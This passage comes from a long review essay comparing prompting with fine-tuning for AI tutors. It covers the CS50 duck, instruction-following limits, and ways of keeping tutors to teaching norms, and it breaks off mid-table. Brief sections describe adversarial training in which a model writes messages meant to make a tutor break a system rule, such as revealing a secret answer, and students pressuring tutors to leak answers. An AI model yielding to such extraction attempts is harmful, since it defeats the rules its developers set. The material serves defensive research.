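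The rate rose when CS50 switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, from 20% to 25% of replies and from 44% to 56% of conversations. The students and assignments may also have changed, so the new model may not have caused the increase. Liu and colleagues attribute the code blocks to "instruction dilution", their name for a model neglecting some of the instructions in a long, detailed prompt. The logs can't confirm this because they include no comparison with a shorter prompt. GPT-4o may simply have had a stronger tendency to write code.

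### Four versions of the duck

Liu and colleagues then compared four versions:

- V0 was the prompt already in use.
- V1 was a stricter prompt. If a student asked about their code, the model was to offer encouragement and leading questions, and "not diagnose errors or provide future steps".
- V2 added four example interactions to a prompt based on V1.
- V3 also built on V1's prompt, but used a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 50 conversations.

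The first test, in summer 2024, compared V1 with V0 on 50 real student queries. Twenty-nine teaching fellows, the students and graduates who help teach the course, made 1,309 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two replies, one from each version.

| Type of query | Preferred V0 | Preferred V1 | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating code | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| Debugging | 53% | 46% | 2% |
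| Error messages | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Introductory coding | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| Concepts | 26% | 27% | 46% |

Weighted by the number of queries of each type, this comes to about 47% for V1 and 43% for V0. V1 did best when students asked for code and worst on debugging, where its ban on diagnosing errors had the most effect. One fellow complained that V0 gave too much help at once but still couldn't choose V1 without knowing what help would follow. This is a weakness of the test, because a leading question only starts a tutoring exchange, and judging it alone favours the version that gives all its help in the first reply.

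Fellows with at least two semesters of experience preferred V1 on debugging by 52% to 46%, which implies that the less experienced fellows preferred V0 in over 60% of their debugging comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who taught before the duck existed are less enthusiastic about a very helpful bot. Experienced fellows may also have seen more students copy an answer and learn nothing from it.

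GPT-4, as a judge, preferred V1 more clearly, in 25.5 of the 50 cases against 15 for V0. Liu and colleagues report that it agreed with human preferences 82% of the time, but they counted matches leniently. The judge only had to agree with any of three human choices: the development team's, the most common one among all fellows, or the most common one among experienced fellows.

In the second comparison, held in autumn 2024, teaching fellows from Harvard and Yale (72 in total) had whole conversations with two versions at a time and then picked one. All versions now used GPT-4o-mini, the only one of these models that CS50 could fine-tune at the time. This avoided the most common flaw in such comparisons, which is that the fine-tuned tutor starts from a different model than the tutors it is compared with.

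Across 480 comparisons, fellows chose V2 and V3 over V0 about 60% of the time. One wrote that V2 "actually makes me talk to it and figure it out myself". V3 had a slight edge over V2, but the confidence intervals of their ratings overlapped, so the test didn't show whether fellows preferred fine-tuning to four examples. The test was too small to show this. If the three pairings came up equally often, each had about 160 comparisons, while reliably distinguishing a true 55% preference from an even split takes nearly 800.

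The 60% measures the combined effect of V2's stricter instructions and its examples, because V2 differs from V0 in both and this round did not include V1. V1 had roughly tied with V0 in the summer, but that doesn't show that the examples made the difference here, because the summer test used single replies and V1 may look much better over a whole conversation. Adding V1 to the second round would have separated the two effects.

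The comparison of V2 with V3 also gave prompting four examples and fine-tuning 50. That is reasonable for choosing a product, since few developers would put 50 conversations in a prompt, but it is weaker evidence on whether changing the weights works better than changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often V2 and V3 produced code blocks, the behaviour that led to the project. Some fellows found V3 too wordy and occasionally too eager to give complete answers.

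### Other tests on the same model

Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback*, made a similar comparison and included the step that the CS50 test left out. They used Code Llama 7B, a small open model, to review Java programs containing typical student mistakes. One version used a plain prompt, another added three examples to that prompt, and a third used the plain prompt after fine-tuning. The training data came from 425 programs with feedback, all written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They tested each trained version on kinds of bug that it had not seen in training.

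| Measure | Plain prompt | Three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the main mistake | 20% | 54% | 61% |
| Gives a helpful hint | 26% | 46% | 60% |
| Contains a misleading suggestion | 83% | 60% | 47% |

Adding three examples to the prompt produced most of the improvement in finding the mistake and more than half of the improvement in hints. Fine-tuning did better on all three measures but used over a hundred times as many examples.

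The gap between the last two columns is less certain than it looks. The first author rated the replies, and a second researcher cross-checked the labels. Kumar and colleagues also report the fine-tuned model's accuracy as 49% on one group of bugs and 52% on the other, which can't average to 61%. If these figures measure the same thing as the 61%, fine-tuning did no better than three examples at finding the mistake. The base model gave misleading suggestions in 83% of its replies, so these gains are mostly in getting the programming right. A current model would need much less help with the programming.

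Fine-tuning doesn't always beat prompting on educational tasks. In *From Words to Wisdom* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 did no better at labelling student dialogue than the same model prompted with or without examples. In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned to grade short answers started well below the original model and caught up only as examples were added to the prompt. Labelling and grading are different from tutoring, but these results suggest that training on a small dataset may not beat a good prompt.

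### What examples cost and what they miss

The model processes the examples again before every reply. If four examples take up 1,000 tokens, they add 10 billion tokens of input over 10 million messages. Fifty examples of the same length would add 125 billion. Providers often charge less for text that repeats between calls, which reduces the added cost. Longer prompts may also make a model more likely to fail to follow instructions, which is one reason Liu and colleagues turned to fine-tuning. But their fine-tuned model had its own running costs, which they planned to reduce by choosing a shorter prompt to suit each query.

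Coverage is a bigger problem for teaching. In the 50 conversations behind V3, the duck was supposed to tactfully decline requests for code, guide students through debugging questions, and answer general questions informatively. Four examples can barely cover these three situations, let alone show how each changes when a student is frustrated or nearly finished.

A poorly balanced set of examples can also bias the model toward one kind of response. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained a single example, the answer it showed affected accuracy for most models. A few examples that covered each possible answer did as well as larger sets, or better. The equivalent in tutoring would be to include some exchanges where the tutor withholds the answer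 and others where the tutor explains it, so that the model has examples of when to do each.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that adding an example to the prompt had mixed effects on feedback in a statistics course. The model gave considerably more feedback about the process of solving a problem, but somewhat less that helps students monitor their own work. It also gave far more "self-feedback", which addresses the student as a person, typically as praise. The model may have copied the praise along with the useful part of the example.

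Strong models sometimes make little use of examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), corrupting the worked solutions in a maths prompt hardly affected most models' accuracy, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 sometimes did slightly better with the corrupted ones. These models could already solve the problems, so the examples gave them little new information. Teaching examples could matter more because they demonstrate a preference that conflicts with the model's usual behaviour, but the study did not test this.

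### Hundreds of examples

Current models can read prompts with hundreds of examples, which might solve the coverage problem without any training. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts on two Llama models in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*. The smaller model kept getting better at sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories until it had 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 in total. Shuffling the examples still changed accuracy by 2 to 3%.

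Gains were small for translation, the main task in which the model had to write freely. Tutoring is closer to translation than to sorting messages because many different replies can be good, so thousands of example dialogues probably wouldn't help a tutoring model much.

Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they gave two models the same general question-and-answer examples, either in the prompt or as training data. With prompting, the quality of first replies stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. For Mistral 7B, prompting and fine-tuning worked about equally well up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning worked better beyond that. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting worked better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match it.

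For the second reply in a conversation, however, fine-tuning helped, while adding more examples to the prompt gave worse results than having none. Each example was a single question and answer, and the prompted models seem to have copied that format too closely. Extending the three original examples to two turns raised Llama's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44. Modern chat models have had far more training in conversation than these pretrained ones, so the effect is probably smaller now. Still, most tutoring happens after the first reply, and it takes little effort to write sample dialogues that continue until the student makes progress.

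A prompt can draw on hundreds of tutoring examples without including them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o up to 320 short maths conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's response to a student's mistake. GPT-4o wrote a list of steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then put only this list into the prompt and had the model respond to 122 new mistakes.

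Guidance drawn from one to three conversations was unstable, and replies based on it scored near or below the experts' replies. With more conversations, scores rose above the experts' and then levelled off. Guidance from the full set beat a framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors by about 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Most of this advantage came from tone, as the replies scored 0.45 points higher for how caring they were and 0.17 higher for usefulness, though the difference in usefulness could be due to chance.

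GPT-4o also did the scoring, so its scores for its own replies are somewhat suspect, especially when they put it above experts. Scoring with Grok 4 Fast, a different company's model, gave similar results. Experienced tutors' ratings correlated well with GPT-4o's on caring (0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which covered whether the reply guided students to correct themselves. The method failed with Claude 3 Haiku, an older, weaker model.

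Cho and colleagues compared kinds of written guidance but did not fine-tune any models. A direct test of prompting against fine-tuning for tutoring would put 50 full dialogues in one model's prompt, fine-tune a copy of the model on the same 50, and have teachers compare the two over several turns. Neither their study nor the CS50 study ran such a test.

### Choosing examples for each message

A system can retrieve a few examples that suit the student's latest message instead of sending every example. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system computes embeddings for the stored examples in advance, compares them with the embedding of the new message, and adds the closest matches to the prompt.

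*Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) uses examples in the prompt to grade student answers. For each answer, the system looks for similar answers that have already been graded and puts three of them in the prompt. When graded answers to the same question are available, it searches only those. Choosing similar examples suits grading because two similar answers to the same question usually deserve similar marks.

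In Upasani and colleagues' sorting task, choosing the most similar examples worked best when the prompt had room for relatively few. Random examples did better in larger sets, probably because the closest matches repeated one another. For a tutor that adds three or four exchanges per message, retrieval by similarity looks like the better choice.

Searching for example dialogues by topic can miss the ones that best fit the teaching situation. When a student writes "I got x = 5", such a search will find other exchanges about equations, including many where the student was stuck. A more useful example might come from a lesson on fractions, where a student had just given a correct answer and the tutor asked for a reason. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* (2025) describes a system that comes closer to matching by situation. The system tracks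 what a user wants during a conversation, and searches using the user's latest turn and the preceding history. One of the two embedding models the paper compares was trained to give similar numbers to turns that do the same job in a conversation, such as making a request, even when the subject differs. A tutor could use the same approach to match "correct answer, no explanation" across topics, provided someone had collected good exchanges for that situation.

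## Long prompts, long conversations and insistent students

Every rule and sample exchange makes a prompt longer. The CS50 team blamed "instruction dilution" for the code in its duck's replies. Other researchers have measured how many instructions a model can follow at once and how long it keeps following them, mostly in tasks unrelated to teaching.

### Many instructions at once

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Models also tended to include words near the start of the list more often than later ones.

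Newer models do far better on this test. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, repeated it in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that current models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750.

A tutor's prompt rarely contains more than a few dozen instructions, but a model that does well on the test with that many may still fail as a tutor. Each instruction in the test is to include a particular word, which is about the easiest kind of instruction, and the score is the share of instructions that the model follows. A tutor that follows nine rules about tone and length but breaks the tenth by stating the answer would score 90%.

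In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and software checked the results. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest named words to use or avoid. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
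|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

Some of this decline is arithmetic. If a model follows each rule with probability p, and failures are independent, it follows all N rules with probability p^N. With 10 rules, 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's essays followed every rule, which implies that p is about 99.4%. At that rate, 77% of its essays would have followed every rule with 40 rules. Only 24% did, which implies a p of about 96.5%. So adding rules also made the model more likely to break each one. This drop in p is more striking because the added rules were easier than the five fixed ones.

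Eliav's result is what we would expect if the CS50 team's explanation is right. A 1,000-token prompt like the duck's could easily contain 20 to 40 instructions. But the result doesn't prove that dilution caused the duck's code blocks.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 14 models on writing tasks with up to 12 rules and found that they became unreliable beyond five or six. Breaking one rule in a reply barely predicted breaking another (the average correlation was 0.017). Compliance with relational rules deteriorated 2.4 times as fast as compliance with rules about individual words. Most teaching norms relate the reply to something the student has said or done, so compliance with them may deteriorate more than tests based on word lists suggest.

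Some simple-looking rules are hard for models to follow even on their own. In *When Instructions Multiply*, by Harada and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o included a required keyword 98% of the time but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the result is relevant to tutor prompts, which often limit the number of sentences.

Reformatting a long prompt is unlikely to help much. Eliav found no reliable advantage for bulleted lists over plain text. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. Removing rules that matter little seems more likely to help, although a prompt can also be too short, as Lane and Kageler's 50-word version seemed to be.

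### Following a rule through a long conversation

A model that follows an instruction in its first reply may stop following it later. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in simulated conversations of 50 turns. The simulated user stated rules about form or style, taken from real chats, and then asked a series of everyday questions.

Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the user gave a single rule, by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user added three rules one at a time. Part of the 63% drop comes from the growing number of rules, because each reply had to satisfy every rule in force at that point. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost up to 12% with one rule and 40% when the rules accumulated.

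When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation. The conversation's length therefore can't be the whole problem. How recently the rule was stated seems to matter too, so restating it may help. However, accuracy fell faster after the replacement than it had after the first turn.

Stronger models hold up better, at least over shorter conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gave seven models one rule each and tested them at five points between turns 3 and 12. A reply passed if it followed the rule and also answered the user's question. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 90% to 100% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62% of the time. The average across all seven barely changed, from 91% at turn 3 to 90% at turn 12. In a further test of the six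 steadier models, using only rules about numbers, format and logic, compliance fell from 94% at turn 12 to 90% at turn 50.

These figures are rough because each model had only 125 scored replies in the main test and the paper's tables aren't fully consistent. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall, but its scores on the five types of rule average 89%.

The models usually still had access to the rules they broke. After each failure, Zhu and Yuan asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to state the rule, and it could do so in 70 of 79 cases. At turn 50, the six models could recite every numerical rule but followed only 79% of them, and all the failures involved counting something within the reply. "Only ask one question at a time" also requires this kind of counting.

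Small models have more trouble, especially when the rules change. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in conversations where the user added, amended and withdrew rules. The model followed 89% of the active rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. It also kept applying withdrawn rules about 11% of the time. A tutor has to drop rules too, for instance when it has left a student to work alone and the student turns out to need a demonstration.

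In all three studies the user stated the rules, whereas a school would put them in the system prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) built its tests from real system prompts for custom chatbots. It found that models often overlooked relevant restrictions or mishandled conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Fine-tuning on realistic examples helped considerably but didn't make the models fully reliable.

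Long conversations also cause a problem largely unrelated to standing rules. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared models that received a whole task in one message with models that received it piece by piece. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower when the task came in pieces. The models' ability fell slightly, but they became much less consistent and didn't recover after taking a wrong turn.

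The 39% figure is relevant to tutoring because students reveal what they misunderstand over many messages. A tutor that settles on the wrong diagnosis in its second reply could spend the rest of the session on a misconception the student doesn't have. However, the figure doesn't measure how often models fail to follow a system prompt.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. A fine-tuning result in *Found in Conversation* fits this view. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters to respond to piecemeal information as the models already did to a complete request. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, without any stronger model to learn from.

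### What a 2% failure rate does to a session

If a tutor follows a norm in 98% of its replies and failures are independent, the chance that it follows the norm in all 20 replies of a session is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About a third of such sessions would therefore contain at least one breach. The human sessions in TutorMoments averaged 384 turns, about half of them the tutor's, and over 192 replies the chance of no breach drops to 2%. For 95% of 20-reply sessions to be free of breaches, a tutor would have to follow the norm in 99.7% of its replies.

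The CS50 logs provide a check on the assumption of independence. About 22% of the duck's replies contained a code block, and conversations averaged about 7.5 replies. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of containing code, roughly 84% of conversations (1 − 0.78^7.5) would have contained some, but Liu and colleagues found code in 48%.

Differences in length explain part of the gap. Very short conversations have few chances to include code, and the extra replies in long ones don't make up for this, because long conversations almost certainly include some already. If half the conversations had 2 replies and half had 13, the average would still be 7.5, but the prediction would fall to 68%. For length alone to explain the 48%, about two-thirds of the conversations would have to contain a single reply and the rest average around 20. That seems unlikely, so the code was probably concentrated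 in certain conversations. Vasileva's finding of near-independence doesn't conflict with this, because it concerned different rules within one reply.

Because failures cluster, fewer sessions contain a breach than the 67% figure implies, but the affected sessions have more breaches each. With a 2% failure rate, a 20-reply session contains 0.4 breaches on average, which could mean that one student in ten sees four breaches and the rest see none. In CS50, the affected students probably included many who kept asking for code, and they were the ones the staff most wanted the duck to guide.

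### Ranking the teacher's instructions above the student's

A tutor's system prompt and the student's messages can conflict, so AI companies train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by who gave them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the model provider's system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's message, the user's messages and the output of tools such as web search. A school or company that builds a tutor on OpenAI's models would normally put its teaching instructions in the developer's message.

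Formally, the ranking means that the model starts with the set of all possible replies and goes through the instructions from highest rank to lowest. Let B be the set of replies that are still acceptable and C the set that the next instruction allows. If B and C overlap, B ∩ C becomes the new set of acceptable replies. If they don't, the model ignores that instruction and keeps B.

For example, a developer might tell a tutor never to state the final answer. If a student asks for a hint in Spanish, the tutor can follow both instructions, so it should give the hint in Spanish. If the student asks for the final answer, the instructions conflict, and the developer's takes priority.

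Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking with reinforcement learning. Each task contained a high-ranking rule that a short program could check, such as a ban on revealing a password. A second model wrote a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and the program scored the replies.

A model could also score well on such tasks by refusing everything that looks suspicious, so the researchers included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. Tutors likewise need to withhold the answer without refusing harmless questions, such as what "coefficient" means.

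Average performance on 16 tests rose from 84% to 94%. In one test, the prompt gave a maths tutor an answer that it could hint at but not reveal, and the user tried to extract it. With the rule in the system message, GPT-5-Mini already protected the answer 96% of the time before the training, and 99% afterwards.

The training also made the model slightly less pleasing. A score that reflects users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66% on questions typical of ChatGPT use. Changes in style could explain some of the drop, but we would also expect a drop if people prefer replies that give them what they asked for. Preference training pushes a model towards those replies, and a tutor's system prompt has to counteract that training each time a student repeats a request.

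A ranking also settles only clear conflicts. If the rule is "Do not give away solutions prematurely" and a student has made three honest attempts, the rule may allow showing the solution, so the model can't resolve the case by checking whose instructions rank higher. "Never state the final answer" is much easier to enforce but a worse norm, because some students need to see a worked solution. The secret-answer test measures compliance only with this stricter kind of rule.

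*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that tutors fine-tuned for teaching were not reliably more resistant to persistent pressure than prompted ones.

### Reminders and lesson plans

Developers can do a lot about these problems without changing the tutor's weights. The least demanding option is to repeat the rule. When Zhu and Yuan placed it before each reply, the models recovered 62% of their lost compliance and used 13% more tokens.

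Reminders work less well when the right behaviour changes. In a separate test, the user changed a rule but the reminder stayed the same, and models followed the old rule 74% of the time. Updating the reminder eliminated this error. Software can repeat a fixed rule such as "ask one question at a time" throughout a session, but if a rule depends on whether the student is still stuck, the software has to detect that to give the right reminder.

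Asking the model to write a short plan before each reply, listing the rules that currently apply, can make it follow fewer of them. When Varshney and Yadav had Llama 3.1 8B list the current rules before answering, the share of rules it followed fell from 79% to 59%. Only 0.3% of its lists were correct, so it was mostly working from bad instructions. A current large model would surely write better lists, and planning may well help it, but this result is a good reason to test a planning step before relying on it.

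Supplying the correct list from outside raised the share of rules that Llama followed from 80% to 88% in a similar set of conversations. But the list had to leave out withdrawn rules. When it included them under a heading that told the model not to follow them, the model applied them 38% of the time, compared with 13% with no list. Varshney and Yadav put the running cost of an earlier system of this kind, built for programming, at about 1.5 times the normal cost. Their own lists also came from a script with access to every change the user had made, and a tutor has no equivalent source for what a student understands.

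Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, used a separate planner to track the student. For each topic, a language model first mapped up to 20 subtopics, showing which ones a student must master before others. At each step, the planner chose a subtopic and a small language model asked a Socratic question about it, one that leads the student to reason towards the idea. The language model then judged whether the reply showed understanding and passed its judgement to the planner. A session succeeded if a simulated student mastered every subtopic within 100 steps.

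| Tutor | Sessions | Full mastery |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL 7B alone | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 30 | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 30 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with planner | 50 | 78% |
| TutorRL 7B with planner | 50 | 82% |

TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for tutoring. Its rise from 0% to 82% is the cleanest comparison because both rows use the same language model. The two rows with a planner suggest that fine-tuning for tutoring made little difference once the planner was in place, since 78% and 82% are well within each other's margin of error.

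The larger models knew the subjects well enough but had trouble inferring from the conversation how much practice the student needed on each subtopic. When Tio and colleagues gave them this information, both GPT-5-mini and Gemini succeeded every time. In the second half of its sessions, Gemini also increasingly jumped to the final topic or produced output the system couldn't use. The planner stayed consistent, probably because it read a fixed-size summary instead of a growing transcript.

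But the test heavily favours the planner, which was trained for 50 million steps on simulated students that followed the same formula as those in the test. In this formula, the chance of a good answer after n exchanges on a subtopic is n/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k is the number of exchanges the student needs. The chance is 0 until the student has mastered the prerequisites. The formula doesn't include the tutor's words, so a brilliant question and a useless one produce the same learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a separate planner can keep track of a long lesson, but almost no evidence about the quality of the Socratic dialogue. The repair also requires training, though only for the planner.

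*KELE* (Peng, Yuan et al., 2025) likewise divides Socratic teaching between a model that plans and a model that talks to the student. Its teaching model, SocratTeachLLM, outperformed the much larger GPT-4o on all of the paper's measures of Socratic teaching. However, SocratTeachLLM was fine-tuned for this kind of teaching, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of fine-tuning. Giving GPT-4o the same planner would be a fairer test.

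### Checking the draft, and the delay

A second model can also read each draft before the student sees it and send it back if it breaks a norm. Zhu and Yuan's full method added a check like this to the reminder and recovered up to 24 percentage points of compliance on rules that didn't change.

Even an imperfect checker could make a large difference over a session. If a tutor breaks a norm in 2% of replies and the checker catches and fixes 80% of those breaches, the breach rate falls to 0.4%. The chance of a 20-reply session without a breach rises from 67% to 92%, again assuming breaches are independent. The benefit would be smaller if the checker tended to miss the same kind of breach each time, which is likely when the checker and the tutor are the same model.

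Checking each draft makes the student wait longer. Suppose a draft takes three seconds, a check takes one, and one draft in ten needs a three-second rewrite. The student waits 3 + 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.3 seconds on average. Without a check, the student could start reading after perhaps half a second, while the model was still writing. The tutor has to hold back the whole reply until it is checked, because the answer might be in the last sentence.

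A planner also adds delay. Tio and colleagues measure session length in steps, not seconds, but each step required the language model to ask a question and judge the reply. With the planner, TutorRL used about 64 steps per session, so a full session involved well over 100 calls to the model. A four-second wait is probably acceptable to a student working through a problem, but less so to one who wants a definition. A fine-tuned tutor that followed the norm on its first attempt would avoid this wait.

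Some norms are easy to check, because a short script can find a code block or count question marks. Deciding whether a hint gave too much help requires a model's judgement, and the judge model in TutorMoments missed almost half of the pushes for rigor that teachers had noted in human sessions. A checker that missed as many problems would let many poor replies through.

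## Teaching norms that are hard to write down

Reminders, planners and draft checkers can only enforce a norm that somebody has put into words. Jurenka and colleagues, who introduced Google's fine-tuned tutor LearnLM-Tutor in a 2024 report, argued that much of good teaching is never put into words. This was one of their main reasons for choosing fine-tuning over prompting.

### The argument from unstated knowledge

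Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A prompt improves a model's teaching only by describing what good teaching is.
2. Much of what teachers know is intuition that they struggle to put into words, and it depends on the student, the subject and the moment.
3. Research can't supply the missing description, because it hasn't established which teaching practices are best.
4. A prompt therefore captures only the surface of good teaching.

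Jurenka and colleagues point out that, under the first premise, the prompt writer would have to list what the tutor should do and when, what it should avoid and when, and all the exceptions. For example, "Ask one question at a time" is easy to write, but a student revising for a test might want five quick questions at once.

They base the second premise largely on their own attempts at prompting. Telling the model to ask for the student's grade level and choose suitable vocabulary worked well. They found most other teaching behaviour too nuanced for a prompt, but give no numbers.

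The third premise has more support. Jurenka and colleagues cite a review that extracted thirty teaching principles from only nine sources. If a lesson could use or omit each one, there would be about a billion combinations (2^30), not counting details such as how far apart to space practice sessions. Most studies also test one practice on a small, uniform group of learners, so it is hard to know where else the result applies.

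Jurenka and colleagues compare prompted tutors with intelligent tutoring systems, older software that mostly follows rules written by its developers. Each hour of tutoring took an estimated 200 to 300 hours to develop, and the systems couldn't hold an open conversation. A prompted language model is faster to build and far more flexible, but in their view it has the same basic limit, because its teaching depends on what its designers can put into words. A fine-tuned model could avoid this limit by learning from data, as deep learning did when it replaced rule-based systems in other fields.

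The comparison is imperfect. When a student does something unexpected, a rule-based tutor may have no suitable rule, but a language model can still draw on what it learned in training, including what people have written about teaching. A prompt might therefore only need to bring out good teaching that the model can already produce, which takes much less text than describing that teaching in full.

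### PolyPilot

Polygence, a company that pairs high-school students with PhD-level tutors for research projects, found the limits of prompting when it tried to build an AI tutor. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes PolyPilot, which a Polygence team built with GPT-4 in early 2024 to guide students from a first idea to a finished project.

The team divided the project into five stages and wrote a prompt for each. As they added instructions for new situations, the prompts grew to between 500 and 1,000 words, and GPT-4 did not follow every instruction. Splitting the stages into smaller steps, with prompts of 200 to 300 words, improved the results, but the teaching was still limited. The team then added checkpoints where a human tutor decided whether a student was ready to continue. The checkpoints also helped but did not solve the underlying problems.

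71 students used PolyPilot, and the team spent months revising it in response to their feedback. The team also tried newer models (GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and a system that retrieved good examples for the model to use. By early 2025 the team had concluded that prompting couldn't produce a tutor that met the standard of its human tutors.

Part of the gap is in how much the tutor talks. Students contributed 10.5% of the words when talking to PolyPilot and 29.9% when talking to a human tutor. Students' turns were about equally long with both (25.5 and 23.4 words), so PolyPilot's turns must have been several times as long as a human tutor's. Some of this difference may arise because PolyPilot used typed chat and the human tutors used video calls.

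PolyPilot is decent evidence that months of careful prompting weren't enough for this task with the models of the time. It is weaker evidence for the argument from unstated knowledge. The team kept adding to the prompt to cover new situations, which fits that argument. But Perczel and colleagues also had trouble getting GPT-4 to avoid a "wall of text", and "keep replies short" is easy to write down. In that case GPT-4 failed to follow a stated norm, and the improvement from shorter prompts suggests that some of the other problems were failures of the same kind.

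The account also comes from one company, and two of its three authors are Polygence's chief executive and chief operating officer. Polygence went on to build a fine-tuned tutor, TeachLM, from recordings of its own sessions, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that prompting falls short. That conclusion may still be right, but Polygence did not put TeachLM through the same test. It evaluated TeachLM with simulated students and with staff members playing students, so we don't know whether TeachLM would have got the 71 PolyPilot users to a finished project. Guiding a research project for months is also much harder than helping with an equation, so a prompt that fails at the first could be fine for the second.

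Perczel and colleagues also tried the learning modes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had added to their chatbots. They found several faults, such as offering multiple-choice questions instead of open ones, and rephrasing a problem when a student was confused instead of finding out why. They concede that targeted prompting could improve each of these, but they argue that describing all of good teaching this way would be "an impossible task even with unlimited context length".

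### How much a prompt can leave out

That objection matters only if a model needs a full description of the norm. In TutorMoments, a short statement of when to help and when to challenge improved every model's scores, even though it left most of the details to the model.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked whether the replies also met the other ten. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

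In 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 71% for format requirements but only 23% for conditional ones, such as mentioning visas if the trip is international. Many teaching norms are conditional, so 23% is probably the better guide for tutoring. Newer models may do better, since o3-mini already met more unstated requirements than Llama.

Relying on a model to fill the gaps is also risky when the model changes. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. If a developer never wrote down that a tutor should let students try first, because the old model already did this, the tutor could similarly stop doing it after an update.

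Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%. They got better results by searching automatically for the requirements worth stating, which also made prompts up to 43% shorter. A developer could do something similar by hand, testing the model without each instruction and keeping only the ones that make a difference.

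With enough effort, teachers can put some of their unstated knowledge into words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, worked with four experienced maths teachers over several months. Two of them rewrote novice tutors' replies to mistakes by children in grades 1 to 5. In weekly meetings, the researchers asked these teachers what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The researchers turned the answers into three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for. The other two teachers then checked that the steps matched how they worked.

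The researchers tested these steps with GPT-4. Other teachers compared each new reply with the novice tutor's original, without knowing who had written either, and scored the difference from −2 to 2.

| Source of the reply | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
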